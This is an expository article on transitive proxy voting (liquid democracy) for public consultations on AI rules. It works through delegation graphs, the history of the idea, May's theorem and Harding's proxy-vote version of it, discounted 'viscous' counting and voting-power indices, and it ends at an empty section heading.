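# Transitive proxy voting in public consultations on AI rules: how far May's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still hold

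## How a transitive proxy vote works

In a transitive proxy vote, each participant either votes directly or names another participant as a delegate, who may pass on every vote received to another delegate. Most researchers and campaigners call this liquid democracy, though delegative voting and delegable proxy mean much the same thing. The German Pirate Party drew attention to the method by using it for internal decisions, and *Pirates in Wonderland* (Noel, Suzuki and Vetta, 2021) lists similar initiatives by small parties in Sweden, Spain and Argentina.

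Public consultations on rules for artificial intelligence (AI) seem well suited to transitive proxy voting, because the questions are technical and most people with a stake in the answers have no time to study them. An organiser has to decide whether participants may pass their votes along, and work out whether the guarantees known for ordinary voting still hold if they do. The best-known guarantee concerns choices between two options, for which Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that treats all participants alike, treats both options alike and always responds to added support in the right direction. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with three or more options, someone can sometimes gain from an insincere ballot under any rule that lets every option win and gives no single participant all the power. Both theorems assume that each participant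 fills in their own ballot, which is no longer true when participants can delegate.

Participants may vote on a rule for companies, such as whether a developer must report a serious malfunction within three days, or on a principle for a model's own behaviour. In a hypothetical case of the second kind, a member of the public asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to take. The model may refuse (R), answer with cautions (C), such as advice to check with a pharmacist, or answer in full (F). These options lie on a line from the least information to the most, so someone whose favourite is F will usually prefer C to R. Voting theorists call preferences single-peaked when every participant has a favourite on such a line and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Four of the six possible rankings of R, C and F fit that description. The other two put C last, and a participant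 could sincerely hold one of them, believing that a hedged answer gives false reassurance and is worse than either a refusal or the plain facts.

### From ballots to a result

Christoff and Grossi set out the procedure for yes-or-no issues in *Binary Voting with Delegable Proxy* (2017). The procedure works the same way for a choice among R, C and F.

1. Each participant hands in either a ballot, here a complete ranking of the options, or the name of another participant. Those who hand in a ballot are the casting voters.
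2. The organiser draws an arrow from every delegating participant to the delegate they named. Participants and arrows together make up the delegation graph.
3. Starting from each participant in turn, the organiser follows the arrows until they reach a casting voter. That person is the participant's final delegate (a "guru" in much of the literature). Casting voters are their own final delegates.
4. The organiser adds up the voting weights. A casting voter's weight is the number of participants whose chains end with them, themselves included.
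5. The organiser counts each ballot as many times as its weight, under whatever voting rule the consultation has adopted.

Where a consultation puts several questions, a participant may name a different delegate for each one, and every question then has its own graph.

Suppose a panel of nine must choose among R, C and F. Ada names Ben as proxy, Ben and Emil name Dana, and Hugo names Gita. The other five members, Dana, Gita, Ines, Jonas and Kim, submit rankings. In the graph, an arrow runs from each of the four who named a proxy to the person they named. The graph has five separate pieces. Ada, Ben, Dana and Emil form the largest, Hugo and Gita form another, and Ines, Jonas and Kim each stand alone.

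| Casting voter | Votes carried | Voting weight | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Dana, Ben, Ada, Emil | 4 | R, C, F |
| Gita | Gita, Hugo | 2 | C, F, R |
| Ines | Ines | 1 | F, C, R |
| Jonas | Jonas | 1 | F, C, R |
| Kim | Kim | 1 | F, C, R |

If the panel counts first choices only, R has four votes, F three and C two, so R wins. Without the delegated votes, F would have had an outright majority, because three of the five casting voters put F first.

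The result also depends on the voting rule. R wins the count of first choices even though five of the nine votes rank it last. This is a well-known defect of counting only first choices, and delegation does not cause it. A rule that compares the options two at a time would pick C, which beats R by five votes to four and F by six to three.

Step 3 always ends. Each participant has at most one outgoing arrow, so there is only one route to follow. On a panel of nine, that route must reach a casting voter or return to someone already on it within nine steps. For the same reason, no vote can count twice. As long as no route runs in a circle, the weights add up to the number of participants, as they do here.

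### Ordinary proxies and transitive ones

Shareholders have long voted by proxy at company meetings. In standard proxy voting, as Christoff and Grossi describe it, the proxy has to use the vote and cannot pass it on. On the panel, this rule would affect Ada, because she named Ben, who does not vote. If Ada's vote lapsed, Dana's weight would fall to three, and R and F would tie on first choices with three votes each.

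Ada could have avoided the loss by naming Dana directly, but only if she had known of Dana and had known beforehand that Ben would not vote. Swierczek (2012), in *Transitive Delegations in LiquidFeedback*, defends transitivity because it lets people who do not know who is most skilled on a topic delegate to someone they trust, who may know a better-suited person. Swierczek helped develop LiquidFeedback, a program for running such votes. Noel and colleagues add that it would be perverse to let a participant delegate to a better-informed proxy and then forbid that proxy to delegate to someone even better informed.

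The drawback is that Ada has no say over whom Ben chooses. As Noel and colleagues write, "delegation is transitive, but trust is not". Suppose that Ada, if pressed, would have ranked F first. Ada's vote helps R beat F by four to three, whereas a direct vote would have given F the win by the same score.

The usual answer is that Ada can take the vote back. Harding (2022), in *Proxy Selection in Transitive Proxy Voting*, cites Christian Blum and Christina Zuber's definition of liquid democracy, under which participants may vote directly, delegate, pass on the votes they have received, and end a delegation at any time. In a consultation with a closing date, the right to end a delegation protects Ada only if Ada can see, before that date, where the vote has gone and how Dana means to use it.

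### From Dodgson to LiquidFeedback

The method developed in parts over more than a century. In *The Principles of Parliamentary Representation* (1884), Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed a way to avoid wasting votes in districts that elect several members. Candidates could pool their votes once the returning officer had announced the totals. In one example, a seat requires 10,001 votes, and three candidates of the same party have polled 15,000, 8,001 and 7,500. Only the first has enough alone, but together they have 30,501, which is enough for three seats. An elector gives the vote to a candidate "as his absolute property", to use, transfer or leave unused. The scheme was for electing members of parliament, so electors never voted on an issue themselves, and Behrens (2017), in *The Origins of Liquid Democracy*, finds no mention in it of votes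 being transferred a second time.

The economist Gordon Tullock added the direct vote in 1967. Under Tullock's plan, a representative would cast one vote for each person who had chosen that representative, and anyone could instead represent themselves, follow the debates by broadcast and vote "by wire". In *A program for direct and proxy voting in the legislative process*, Miller (1969) proposed that citizens use home computer consoles, which were predicted to be in every home within 20 or 30 years, to vote on bills or to appoint a proxy for as long as they liked. They could withdraw the proxy from one hour to the next, and could vote on major issues themselves while leaving minor ones to the proxy. Neither Tullock nor Miller provided for a proxy who could pass the votes on to another proxy.

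Sources disagree about who supplied that last part. Behrens thinks it may have been the computer scientist Bryan Ford, whose working paper *Delegative Democracy* (2002) proposed replacing mass elections with vote transfers that each individual chooses. Noel and colleagues also credit Ford. In *Direct Voting and Proxy Voting* (2014), Green-Armytage describes Ford's scheme more narrowly, as letting delegates who sit out a particular committee re-delegate their voting power to someone they trust, and connects general chains of delegation with later proposals, including Green-Armytage's own from 2005. But the credit to Ford seems fair, because one of Ford's six principles, as listed in *The Origins of Liquid Democracy*, lets delegates re-delegate their voting weight to each other and doesn't mention committees. Green-Armytage's version is more explicit that a vote may be passed along a chain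 any number of times.

In late 2009 Behrens, Swierczek and two colleagues began to write LiquidFeedback. They had come across the phrase "liquid democracy" around the German Pirate Party, where it was still a vague idea. According to *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020), the phrase was first recorded on a now-defunct wiki, where someone with the handle "sayke" used it, and it still has no standard definition. In *Modeling Liquid Democracy*, presented in August 2026, Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos surveyed 38 papers from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, and found that most of the models in them appear in no more than two or three papers each. A theorem that holds in one model may well fail in another, so we have to specify a model before asking how far May's theorem or the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still holds.

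### Two stages

The model used from here on has two stages. In stage one, the organiser replaces each delegated vote with a copy of the final delegate's ballot, which gives a list of final ballots. Stage two applies a voting rule *f* to that list. If *x*ᵢ is what participant *i* submits and *g*(*i*) is the final delegate of *i*, stage one turns the submissions (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) into the final ballots (*x*_g(1), …, *x*_g(n)), and the result of the vote is *f*(*x*_g(1), …, *x*_g(n)).

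For the panel of nine, stage one yields four ballots ranked R, C, F; two ranked C, F, R; and three ranked F, C, R. Stage two is an ordinary election with these nine ballots. It doesn't need voting weights, because a weight of four is equivalent to four identical ballots.

Harding's own model has three stages because it treats drawing the graph and copying the ballots as separate steps. Neither theorem depends on that division. Harding's addition to the first stage matters more. A participant may hand in an incomplete ranking, which records the comparisons they have settled and leaves the rest open, along with an order of preference among possible delegates. A further rule determines whom each participant may choose. Those with a complete ranking have to vote directly, and those with no views at all may delegate to anyone. The organiser chooses the rule for people in between. Suppose that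 Emil is sure that F is the worst option but cannot decide between R and C. The organiser could let Emil delegate to anyone, or could apply the agreement rule, under which a participant with some settled views may delegate only to someone who shares all of them. Under the agreement rule, Emil could delegate only to Dana, because she is the only one of the five casting voters who ranks F last.

Harding takes the agreement rule seriously because of how people choose delegates. A voter who wants Britain to stay in the European Union, and is unsure only about the intermediate arrangements, will not give their vote to a friend who favours leaving without a deal, however much the friend knows about the EU. That seems right, but it is less clear that an organiser should require participants to choose this way, since a participant may have good reason to trust a delegate who disagrees on one point.

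A chain can also fail at stage one by forming a delegation loop, which means that it returns to a participant already in it and so never reaches a casting voter. If Dana named Ada instead of voting, then Ada, Ben and Dana would form a loop. Their votes would be lost, and so would Emil's, because Emil's delegation leads into the loop. Five votes would remain, three for F and two for C, and F would win.

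Organisers commonly use default votes or backup delegates when a delegation leads to no casting voter. A default vote is a complete ballot, submitted in advance, that the organiser counts instead. A backup delegate is a participant's second or later choice of delegate, used when earlier choices lead to no casting voter. If Dana had named Gita as a backup and nobody else had named one, all four stray votes would pass to Gita, whose weight would rise to six, and C would win. When several people in a loop have backups, someone has to decide whose to use, and the experiments in *Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations* show a trade-off between keeping chains short and keeping to participants' top choices.

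The model leaves out time. LiquidFeedback lets people change their delegations whenever they like, but Grossi and colleagues observe that most of the theory treats delegation as a single event. This simplification is reasonable for a consultation that closes on a fixed day, since only the delegations in force at the close affect the count. A more important gap, according to the same survey, is that much of the research does not consider how participants will use their delegations in a vote. The theorems of May, Gibbard and Satterthwaite are about winners, so their conditions have to hold for delegation and voting taken together.

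As Harding points out, an ordinary vote is a transitive proxy vote in which everyone hands in a complete ballot. Stage one then changes nothing, so anything that can go wrong in ordinary voting can also go wrong in a transitive proxy vote. The good properties of ordinary voting do not carry over as easily. Majority rule may treat the panel's nine final ballots alike, but Dana's decision to hand in a ranking or name a proxy changes four of them at once.

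## May's theorem and its version for proxy votes

Majority rule is one of many ways to settle a yes-or-no question. An organiser could instead require two yes votes for every no, give some participants an extra vote, or declare a tie unless everyone agrees. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, set out four conditions and showed that only majority rule meets all of them.

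Take the question of whether a developer must report a serious malfunction within three days. Each participant submits +1 for yes, −1 for no or 0 to abstain. The rule *f* turns the list of ballots (*d*₁, …, *d*ₙ) into a result, which is +1 if yes wins, −1 if no wins and 0 for a tie. Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, sets out the four conditions in much the same notation:

1. The rule gives exactly one result for every possible list of ballots.
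2. Exchanging two participants' ballots never changes the result (ballot-swap anonymity).
3. Turning every yes into a no and every no into a yes reverses the result, and a tie stays a tie (neutrality). In symbols, *f*(−*d*₁, …, −*d*ₙ) = −*f*(*d*₁, …, *d*ₙ).
4. If yes is winning or tied, and one participant moves towards yes while nobody else changes, then yes wins outright (positive responsiveness). A move from no to abstention counts, as does a move from either of those to yes.

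The fourth condition is stated only for yes, but neutrality extends it to no. May's theorem is that a rule meets all four conditions if and only if it is majority rule, under which yes wins if there are more +1s than −1s, no wins if there are fewer, and the result is a tie if the numbers are equal.

Majority rule meets the conditions. It gives a result for every pair of totals. Swapping ballots between voters doesn't change the totals, and reversing every ballot exchanges them. Any voter's move towards yes improves the yes side's margin by at least one vote, which is enough to break a tie. Proving that no other rule meets the conditions is harder and takes three steps.

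The first step is to show that the result depends only on the totals. Two lists with the same numbers of yeses, noes and abstentions differ only in who submitted which ballot. A series of swaps turns one list into the other, and by ballot-swap anonymity no swap changes the result.

Next, equal totals for yes and no must produce a tie. The University of Georgia lecture slides *May's Theorem* use seven voters, with three on each side and one abstaining. Suppose a rule made yes the winner. If every yes and no vote were reversed, neutrality would require no to win. But the totals would be unchanged, so yes would also have to win, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out a win for no, so the result must be a tie.

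Finally, one extra vote breaks the tie. Suppose three of the seven vote yes, two vote no and two abstain. If one of the yes voters had abstained, the vote would have been tied at two each. Changing that abstention back to a yes moves one ballot towards yes from a tie, so yes wins by positive responsiveness. Repeating this step extends the result to a lead of two, then three, and so on. If no is ahead, we can swap yes and no on every ballot, apply the same argument, and swap them back.

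None of the four conditions is redundant. For each one, Hansen gives a rule that breaks it and meets the other three.

| Condition broken | Rule that meets the other three |
|---|---|
| One definite result | Majority rule, except that equal totals make yes and no both the result |
| Ballot-swap anonymity | Majority rule with the first participant's ballot counted twice |
| Neutrality | Yes needs more than two votes for every no |
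| Positive responsiveness | An option wins only if everyone votes for it, and anything else is a tie |

### An odd number of voters

A simpler version of the theorem is more useful for proxy votes. It assumes an odd number of voters, no abstentions and a rule that always picks a single winner. Majority rule then never produces a tie, and monotonicity can replace the stronger condition of positive responsiveness. Monotonicity means that more support for a winning option never makes it lose.

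Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, proves this version by contradiction. Suppose that three of five voters vote yes and two vote no, but a rule that meets the conditions gives the result no. If every ballot is reversed, two people vote yes and three vote no, and by neutrality yes wins. By ballot-swap anonymity, yes also wins if the two yes votes come from two of the three people who originally voted yes. If the third then switches to yes, the ballots are the same as at the start. Yes was already winning and has gained a vote, so by monotonicity it still wins, which contradicts the assumption that the result for these ballots was no.

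If the rule can declare ties, monotonicity is too weak to single out majority rule. Grossi states that, with two options, every anonymous, neutral and monotonic rule is a quota rule. An option wins if it reaches a fixed number of votes, always more than half, and otherwise the two options tie. With nine voters, the quota can be anything from five to an unreachable ten, but only a quota of five always produces a winner. Christoff and Grossi characterise majority rule similarly in a setting that allows abstentions. They show that it is the quota rule that uses the same threshold for yes and no and for every issue, and leaves as little as possible undecided.

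With an even number of voters, ties are possible again, so positive responsiveness is needed again. May's proof allows abstentions, but the theorem also holds when every voter must take a side. Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019), in *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule*, credit Hervé Moulin with showing this in 1988.

### Harding's version

Harding extends the odd-number version of May's theorem to transitive proxy votes. Each condition now compares the winners from two sets of submissions after the organiser has followed every delegation to its end.

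- Renaming anonymity: the result stays the same if participants exchange names everywhere, including the names written on delegations. This is weaker than ballot-swap anonymity.
- Neutrality: if every yes becomes a no and every no a yes, default votes included, while the delegations stay as they are, the result reverses.
- Addition monotonicity: if an option is winning, and a participant who had delegated votes for it directly instead, it still wins.
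- Deletion monotonicity: if an option is winning, and a participant who had voted against it withdraws that ballot and delegates instead, it still wins.

An ordinary vote without abstentions needs only one monotonicity condition, because a participant who stops voting no must vote yes. In a proxy vote, the participant can also delegate instead of voting directly. In Harding's model, even participants who vote directly rank the possible delegates, so the ranking already determines where their votes go if they withdraw their ballots.

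Harding proves that, with two options and an odd number of participants, all four conditions hold exactly when *f*, the rule applied to the final ballots, is majority rule.

For one direction of the proof, suppose the four conditions hold. They must then hold when everyone votes directly, where renaming the participants only shuffles the ballots, so *f* satisfies ballot-swap anonymity. Neutrality carries over in the same way. For monotonicity, suppose yes is winning and one participant switches from no to yes. We can split the switch into two moves. The participant first withdraws the no and delegates to somebody, then takes the vote back and votes yes. Yes still wins after the first move by deletion monotonicity, and after the second by addition monotonicity. So *f* is anonymous, neutral and monotonic, and by the odd-number version of May's theorem it is majority rule.

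Conversely, suppose *f* is majority rule. If the participants exchange names, the delegation graph keeps its shape and each ballot keeps its voting weight, so the totals stay the same. If all the ballots are reversed, every delegation still leads to the same person, so every final ballot reverses, and so does the result. The two monotonicity conditions are harder to verify because a single decision can change several final ballots.

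With only two options, there is one comparison to make, so a participant either has a view and votes, or has none and may delegate to anyone. Because nobody can have a partial view, the agreement rule and its alternatives never apply, and the theorem holds whichever of them the organiser has chosen. The right to delegate also doesn't depend on what the delegate thinks. Milo's delegation to Nora stands even if Nora starts or stops voting.

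Each participant belongs to a group made up of that participant and everyone whose vote passes through them. If the participant had delegated and now votes yes, the group's final ballots all become yes. If the participant had voted no and now delegates, the group's final ballots were all no before the change. Final ballots outside the group stay the same. In both cases yes cannot lose votes and no cannot gain any, so if yes had a majority, it keeps it.

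Some people who delegate will have a view but want to save time. The organiser cannot distinguish them from people with no view, but the proof does not require this distinction because its conditions concern what participants submit.

### A chain of five

Suppose Lena names Milo as her delegate, Milo names Nora, Nora names Omar, and Omar names Pia, who votes "no". Pia casts all five votes, and "no" wins five to zero. Nora then decides to vote "yes" herself instead of delegating. She now casts Lena's and Milo's votes as well as her own, Pia still casts Omar's, and "yes" wins three to two.

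From this position, Lena, Milo and Omar could each add support for yes by voting directly, and Pia could withdraw her no. The table covers every such change separately.

| Change | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 |
| Lena votes yes | 3 | 2 |
| Milo votes yes | 3 | 2 |
| Omar votes yes | 4 | 1 |
| Pia withdraws her no and names Lena, Milo or Nora | 5 | 0 |
| Pia withdraws her no and names Omar | 3 to 5 | 0 to 2 |

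Yes wins in every row. If Pia names Omar, the two form a delegation loop and, as Harding suggests, cast their default votes. Even if both defaults are no, yes wins by three votes to two.

Lena and Milo change nothing by voting yes, because their votes already count for yes through Nora. Omar's direct vote changes one final ballot, while Pia's withdrawal can change two, her own and Omar's. The effect of a change depends on the participant's position in the graph and how the others have voted, but a change toward one option never helps the other.

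### How much the theorem establishes

Harding describes the theorem as a justification for the model "rather than as a result with practical implications of its own". With two options, most people would expect a proxy vote to differ from an ordinary vote only to the extent that people delegate. The theorem supports that expectation, which is a reason to trust the model when it gives less obvious results for three options.

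That seems slightly too modest, because an organiser who adds delegation to a yes-or-no majority vote does learn that nobody can harm an option by voting for it. But the theorem doesn't help the organiser decide whether to allow delegation, because its conditions hold however many people delegate. Pia decided the matter for all five participants before Nora made up her mind, and all four conditions still held.

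The theorem also depends on several assumptions about the consultation:

- The participants choose between two options.
- The number of participants is odd.
- No vote is lost, since losing one ballot out of five could leave a tie between the other four.
- Each participant has one delegate at a time, who receives the whole vote. If people could split their votes, there would no longer be one final ballot per participant.
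- The organiser counts the final ballots without looking at how they came about.

With three or more options, May's conditions no longer single out one rule. Horan and colleagues point out that the conditions allow any rule that awards points by rank, as long as a higher place always earns more. May had suggested that larger choices reduce to a series of choices between pairs. Hansen quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's reply that this works only if the group's choices are transitive, which they may not be. In the medicine example, a group could prefer, by majority vote, refusing to answering with cautions, answering with cautions to answering in full, and answering in full to refusing. There would then be no overall winner.

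In a footnote to *Incorporating Preference Information into Formal Models of Transitive Proxy Voting*, the thesis from which the paper grew, Harding (2019) suggests dropping the requirement of an odd total and using positive responsiveness instead of monotonicity. That works if positive responsiveness applies to the final ballots, but it is too strong as a condition on what participants submit. Suppose a sixth person joins Lena's group and votes no, which makes the result a tie at three votes each. If Lena then votes yes directly, she adds support for yes, but her vote already counted for yes, so the tie remains and majority rule itself violates the condition.

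Counting only final ballots can change which side wins. Harding mentions a proposal by Paolo Boldi and colleagues under which a vote loses some of its weight each time someone passes it on. Suppose a vote keeps 40 per cent of its weight at each step, and Omar, like Pia, votes no directly. Under majority rule, yes still wins by three to two. With the discount, Nora's vote counts for 1, Milo's for 0.4 and Lena's for 0.16, so no wins by 2 to 1.56.

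Yet the discounted count also meets all four of Harding's conditions, as long as no loop forms, and with five participants it never produces a tie. It ignores names and treats yes and no alike. A participant who votes yes instead of delegating can only add weight to yes or remove it from no, and one who withdraws a no can only remove weight from no. So majority rule is the only rule that meets the conditions if the organiser looks only at the final ballots, but not if the organiser also considers the route each vote took.

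## Equal treatment when some voters carry many votes

Harding's version of May's theorem replaces ballot-swap anonymity with the weaker renaming anonymity. A vote among three people shows why. Ruth votes yes, Sam votes no, and Tess names Ruth as her delegate. The table compares the original result with the results after two kinds of exchange between Ruth and Sam.

| | Ruth | Sam | Tess | Result |
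|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original submissions | yes | no | names Ruth | yes wins 2–1 |
| Ruth and Sam exchange ballots | no | yes | names Ruth | no wins 2–1 |
| Ruth and Sam exchange names everywhere | no | yes | names Sam | yes wins 2–1 |

Exchanging the ballots changes the winner because Tess's vote stays with Ruth, so ballot-swap anonymity fails. Renaming anonymity holds because the name on Tess's delegation changes too, so her vote still goes to whoever votes yes.

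Counting the votes differently would not help, because when nobody has lodged a default vote, no neutral rule that always picks a winner can satisfy ballot-swap anonymity in this example. Ruth and Sam are the only casting voters and they disagree, so exchanging their ballots reverses every ballot. Neutrality requires the result to reverse and ballot-swap anonymity requires it to stay the same, so it must be a tie. An organiser could get that tie by ignoring Tess, but then her delegation would have no effect.

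Majority rule still treats the three final ballots alike, but Ruth's submission determines two of them.

### Which condition amounts to equality?

May wrote of the anonymity condition that "a more usual label is equality". *Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2018) quotes this remark and argues that anonymity and equality are different. In its main example, nine voters are divided in order into three counties of three. Each county takes a majority vote, and the policy that wins in at least two counties wins overall. If voters 1 to 5 want policy A and voters 6 to 9 want policy B, A wins the first two counties. If voters 5 and 9 then exchange ballots, B wins the second and third counties, and so wins overall. The rule therefore breaks ballot-swap anonymity, although no voter seems to have a privileged position.

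A voting rule is equitable if any voter can take any other voter's place through some reshuffling of the whole electorate that never changes the result, however people vote. For example, voter 1 can take voter 4's place if their two counties trade places. If a committee's chair decides alone, no such reshuffling can put an ordinary member in the chair's place. Voters under an equitable rule have no reason to prefer one role to another, and under ballot-swap anonymity they also have no reason to care who gets the other roles.

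A proxy vote that satisfies renaming anonymity gives everyone the same role at the outset, and so an equal opportunity to gain influence, but their influence can become unequal once someone delegates. For example, Ruth, Sam and Tess can each vote, delegate or receive delegations. If Tess delegates to Ruth, then Ruth decides the result and Sam cannot affect it for as long as the delegation stands.

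Neither kind of anonymity is a satisfactory definition of political equality. Ballot-swap anonymity is too strict because it prevents Tess's delegation from breaking a tie. Renaming anonymity is too lax because it would allow an organiser to let the participant with the most delegations decide alone, or to hold a majority vote among the leaders if several tie for the most. The usual idea of one person, one vote lies between the two. It requires that each vote count once, and count the same whether its owner casts it or delegates it.

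### Counting delegated votes for less

The rule *f* in Harding's theorem receives only final ballots, so the theorem assumes this idea without listing it among its four conditions. The discounted count in Lena's group dropped this assumption and still met the four conditions, but that example had only five participants and excluded loops. The rule below is not limited to five participants and allows loops. It is this reference's own derivation, not a published result.

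Suppose a direct ballot counts as 1 and a delegated vote counts as 1/√5 (about 0.447), no matter how many people have passed it on. If a delegation leads into a loop, the default vote that replaces it also counts as 1/√5. The option with the higher score wins.

With an odd number of participants, this rule never produces a tie. Suppose yes has *a* direct votes and *c* delegated ones, while no has *b* direct votes and *d* delegated ones. A tie would require

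*a* − *b* = (*d* − *c*)/√5.

The left side is a whole number and √5 is irrational, so the two sides can be equal only if both are zero. Then *a* = *b* and *c* = *d*, which makes the total number of votes even.

The rule also meets all four of Harding's conditions:

- Renaming anonymity holds because the score depends on who delegated to whom only through the shape of the graph, which an exchange of names leaves intact.
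- Neutrality holds because reversing every ballot and default vote exchanges the two scores.
- For addition monotonicity, suppose yes is winning and a participant who had delegated votes yes instead. Their own vote now counts 1 for yes. Every vote that passes through them also counts for yes, at the same 0.447 as before. The score for yes rises, and the score for no cannot rise.
- For deletion monotonicity, suppose yes is winning and a participant withdraws a no and delegates. Their own vote either moves to yes or counts less for no. The votes that pass through them were already counting for no at 0.447 each, so no cannot gain from them.

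The last condition would fail if default votes counted in full. Suppose Uma votes yes and carries two delegations, for a score of 1.89, while Vera votes no and carries one delegation, from Walt, for a score of 1.45. Vera then withdraws her no and delegates to Walt, which creates a loop. Vera and Walt have both lodged no as their default vote. At full weight, their defaults would score 2 and no would win, even though Vera had withdrawn her support for it. At 0.447 each, the defaults score 0.89 in total and yes still wins.

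The discounted count can disagree with majority rule. If two people vote yes directly and one person votes no while carrying two delegations, yes wins 2 to 1.89. Under equal counting, no would have won three votes to two. The two counts can differ much more than this. For example, 46 direct yes votes would narrowly beat one no voter carrying 100 delegations.

When everyone votes directly, however, the two rules are identical. Harding's proof uses those votes to show that *f* must be majority rule, but they do not determine how much a delegated vote should count. Any irrational number between 0 and 1 could replace 1/√5 in the argument. Renaming anonymity and the other three conditions therefore do not single out majority rule if the organiser may take account of who delegated.

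The theorem holds again if the result must also stay the same when the organiser replaces every delegation with a direct copy of its final delegate's ballot, or of the default vote counted in its place. A proxy vote then has the same result as an ordinary vote with the same final ballots. In an ordinary vote, Harding's four conditions reduce to those of the odd-number version of May's theorem, so the winner must be the majority choice. The discounted count fails the new condition, because in the example with two yes votes, yes wins before the replacement but no wins by three to two after it.

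### Viscous democracy

Some researchers think delegated votes should count for less. Boldi, Bonchi and colleagues (2011), in *Viscous Democracy for Social Networks*, proposed the step-by-step discount from Lena's example for use in large online communities. They were responding to Facebook's April 2009 vote on its terms of use. Facebook had promised to be bound by the result if 30 per cent of its roughly 200 million active users took part, but only about 600,000 did. Delegation could draw more people in, but the researchers thought online contacts were often too weak to justify handing over a whole vote, and they doubted that trust carries over from one delegate to the next.

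In this scheme, members can delegate only to their own contacts on the network. A vote keeps a fraction α of its weight at each step, so a vote *d* steps from its final delegate has weight α^*d*. The 1/√5 rule instead gives every delegated vote the same weight. As α approaches 0, only direct votes count, and as α approaches 1, the scheme becomes ordinary transitive proxy voting.

The choice of α can decide the result. Suppose one casting voter votes yes and has three direct delegations, while another votes no and is at the end of a chain of four delegations. If all votes count equally, the no side wins by five votes to four.

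| α | Yes: three direct delegations | No: a chain of four | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 1.25 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 3.70 | 4.10 | No |

The scores are equal when α is about 0.81. An organiser would have to fix α before seeing any delegations, and it is hard to justify choosing 0.8 over 0.85.

The discount also unfairly disadvantages participants who have little time and few knowledgeable contacts. They are likely to depend on longer chains, so their votes will count for less than those of people who know an expert personally. A vote can also lose weight because a delegate passes it on, which the participant may not have expected. Trust may well weaken along a chain, but participants who worry about this can vote directly. Equal standing is part of the purpose of a public consultation, so the case for equal counting seems stronger than the case for a discount.

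Armstrong, Alouf-Heffetz and Talmon (2024), in *Optimizing Viscous Democracy*, call the method relatively under-studied. They judge it by how accurately it finds a correct answer. This is a different aim from treating participants equally, and it makes sense only for questions that have a correct answer.

### From votes to influence

Even with equal counting, some casting voters have far more influence than others. Once the delegations are fixed, the casting voters hold a weighted majority vote. If nine participants delegate so that five casting voters have weights of 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the first decides every yes-or-no question, however the other four vote.

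Influence is harder to judge when the weights are less extreme. A standard measure, the Banzhaf index, is the probability that a voter's choice decides the result if everyone else votes yes or no by tossing a fair coin. Dhar, Mittal and Thomas (2026), in *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules*, work out an example with four voters that is equivalent to weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1. The voter with two votes has an index of 3/4, and each of the others has 1/4, so a single delegation here makes its recipient three times as influential as anyone else. A second measure, the Shapley–Shubik index, is the probability that a voter gives a side its majority when the voters join it one at a time in random order. Its values are 1/2 and 1/6, the same ratio.

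The next table applies the Banzhaf index to nine participants when one casting voter holds all the delegations.

| Weight of the largest casting voter | Number of other casting voters | Index of the largest | Index of each other casting voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 5 | 94% | 6% |
| 3 | 6 | 78% | 16% |
| 2 | 7 | 55% | 23% |
| 1 | 8 | 27% | 27% |

On the panel of nine that chose among R, C and F, the casting voters had weights of 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1. On a yes-or-no question with the same delegations, Dana would have an index of 87.5 per cent and each of the others would have 12.5 per cent. Hugo's delegation gives Gita two votes, but she would have no more influence than Kim, who has one. Either of them could give Dana a majority, and Dana would lose only if all four of the others united.

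These figures depend on the index's assumption that people vote independently, as if by tossing coins. If Dana's delegators would all have voted as Dana does, the other side would have faced the same four votes without any delegation. Delegation makes a difference when some delegators would have voted differently. The index is therefore of little use for a group whose members delegate because they agree.

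Few voting systems that use representatives would pass May's test either. *Equitable Voting Rules* shows how far a rule can depart from majority rule while giving everyone the same role. In a 27-voter version of the county example, with three regions of three counties each, an option can win with only eight votes, even if the other 19 voters oppose it. It needs to win two regions, which takes two counties in each region and two voters in each of those counties.

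In a proxy vote with equal counting and two options, the winner has more than half of the votes, and each of those votes comes from someone who either supported the option directly or chose a delegate. But the number of people who actually make the decision can be much smaller. Bartholdi and colleagues prove that under an equitable rule for *n* voters, any group that can force a result has at least √*n* members. For nine voters, that means at least three. A vote with weights of 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1 therefore cannot be equitable while the delegations stand, because the delegate with five votes can force the result alone.

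They also prove that majority rule is the only neutral and positively responsive rule under a stronger version of equal roles, in which any six voters can take the places of any other six, in any order. This improves on May's theorem for ordinary votes, but it does not rule out discounting in proxy votes. Renaming anonymity already permits every reshuffling of participants, and discounting remains possible because each participant's delegation moves with them.

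Equal influence is a weaker requirement than equal roles, and it can also be met with an even number of voters. Dhar and colleagues show that, for every number of voters except 2, 4 and 8, some neutral and monotonic rule always picks a winner and gives every voter the same Banzhaf index. An organiser with an even number of participants could therefore avoid ties without favouring anyone, although such rules may be hard to explain to the public.

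The ordinary Banzhaf index gives delegators no influence. But if Omar passes three votes to Pia, she depends on him for most of her weight. Zhang and Grossi (2020), in *Power in Liquid Democracy*, adapted the index to reflect this dependence. They consider every possible group of participants and count a delegated vote only if the group contains the vote's owner, the final delegate and everyone between them.

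In the paper's example, four participants need three votes to pass a proposal, and only participant 4 votes directly. If participant 1 names 2, 2 names 3 and 3 names 4, only two groups can pass the proposal, participants 2, 3 and 4 alone or all four together. Participants 2, 3 and 4 are equally necessary, so each has an index of 1/4, while participant 1 has zero. If the other three all name participant 4 directly, participant 4's index rises to 1/2 and each delegator has 1/4. Participant 4 carries four votes in both cases but depends less on any one person in the second.

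Zhang and Grossi also simulated groups whose members cared about both voting correctly and gaining power. Power was more evenly spread when each member had fewer connections and, more surprisingly, when members cared more about power. The simulated members followed simple rules, so these findings are better treated as hypotheses about real groups.

### The right to take a vote back

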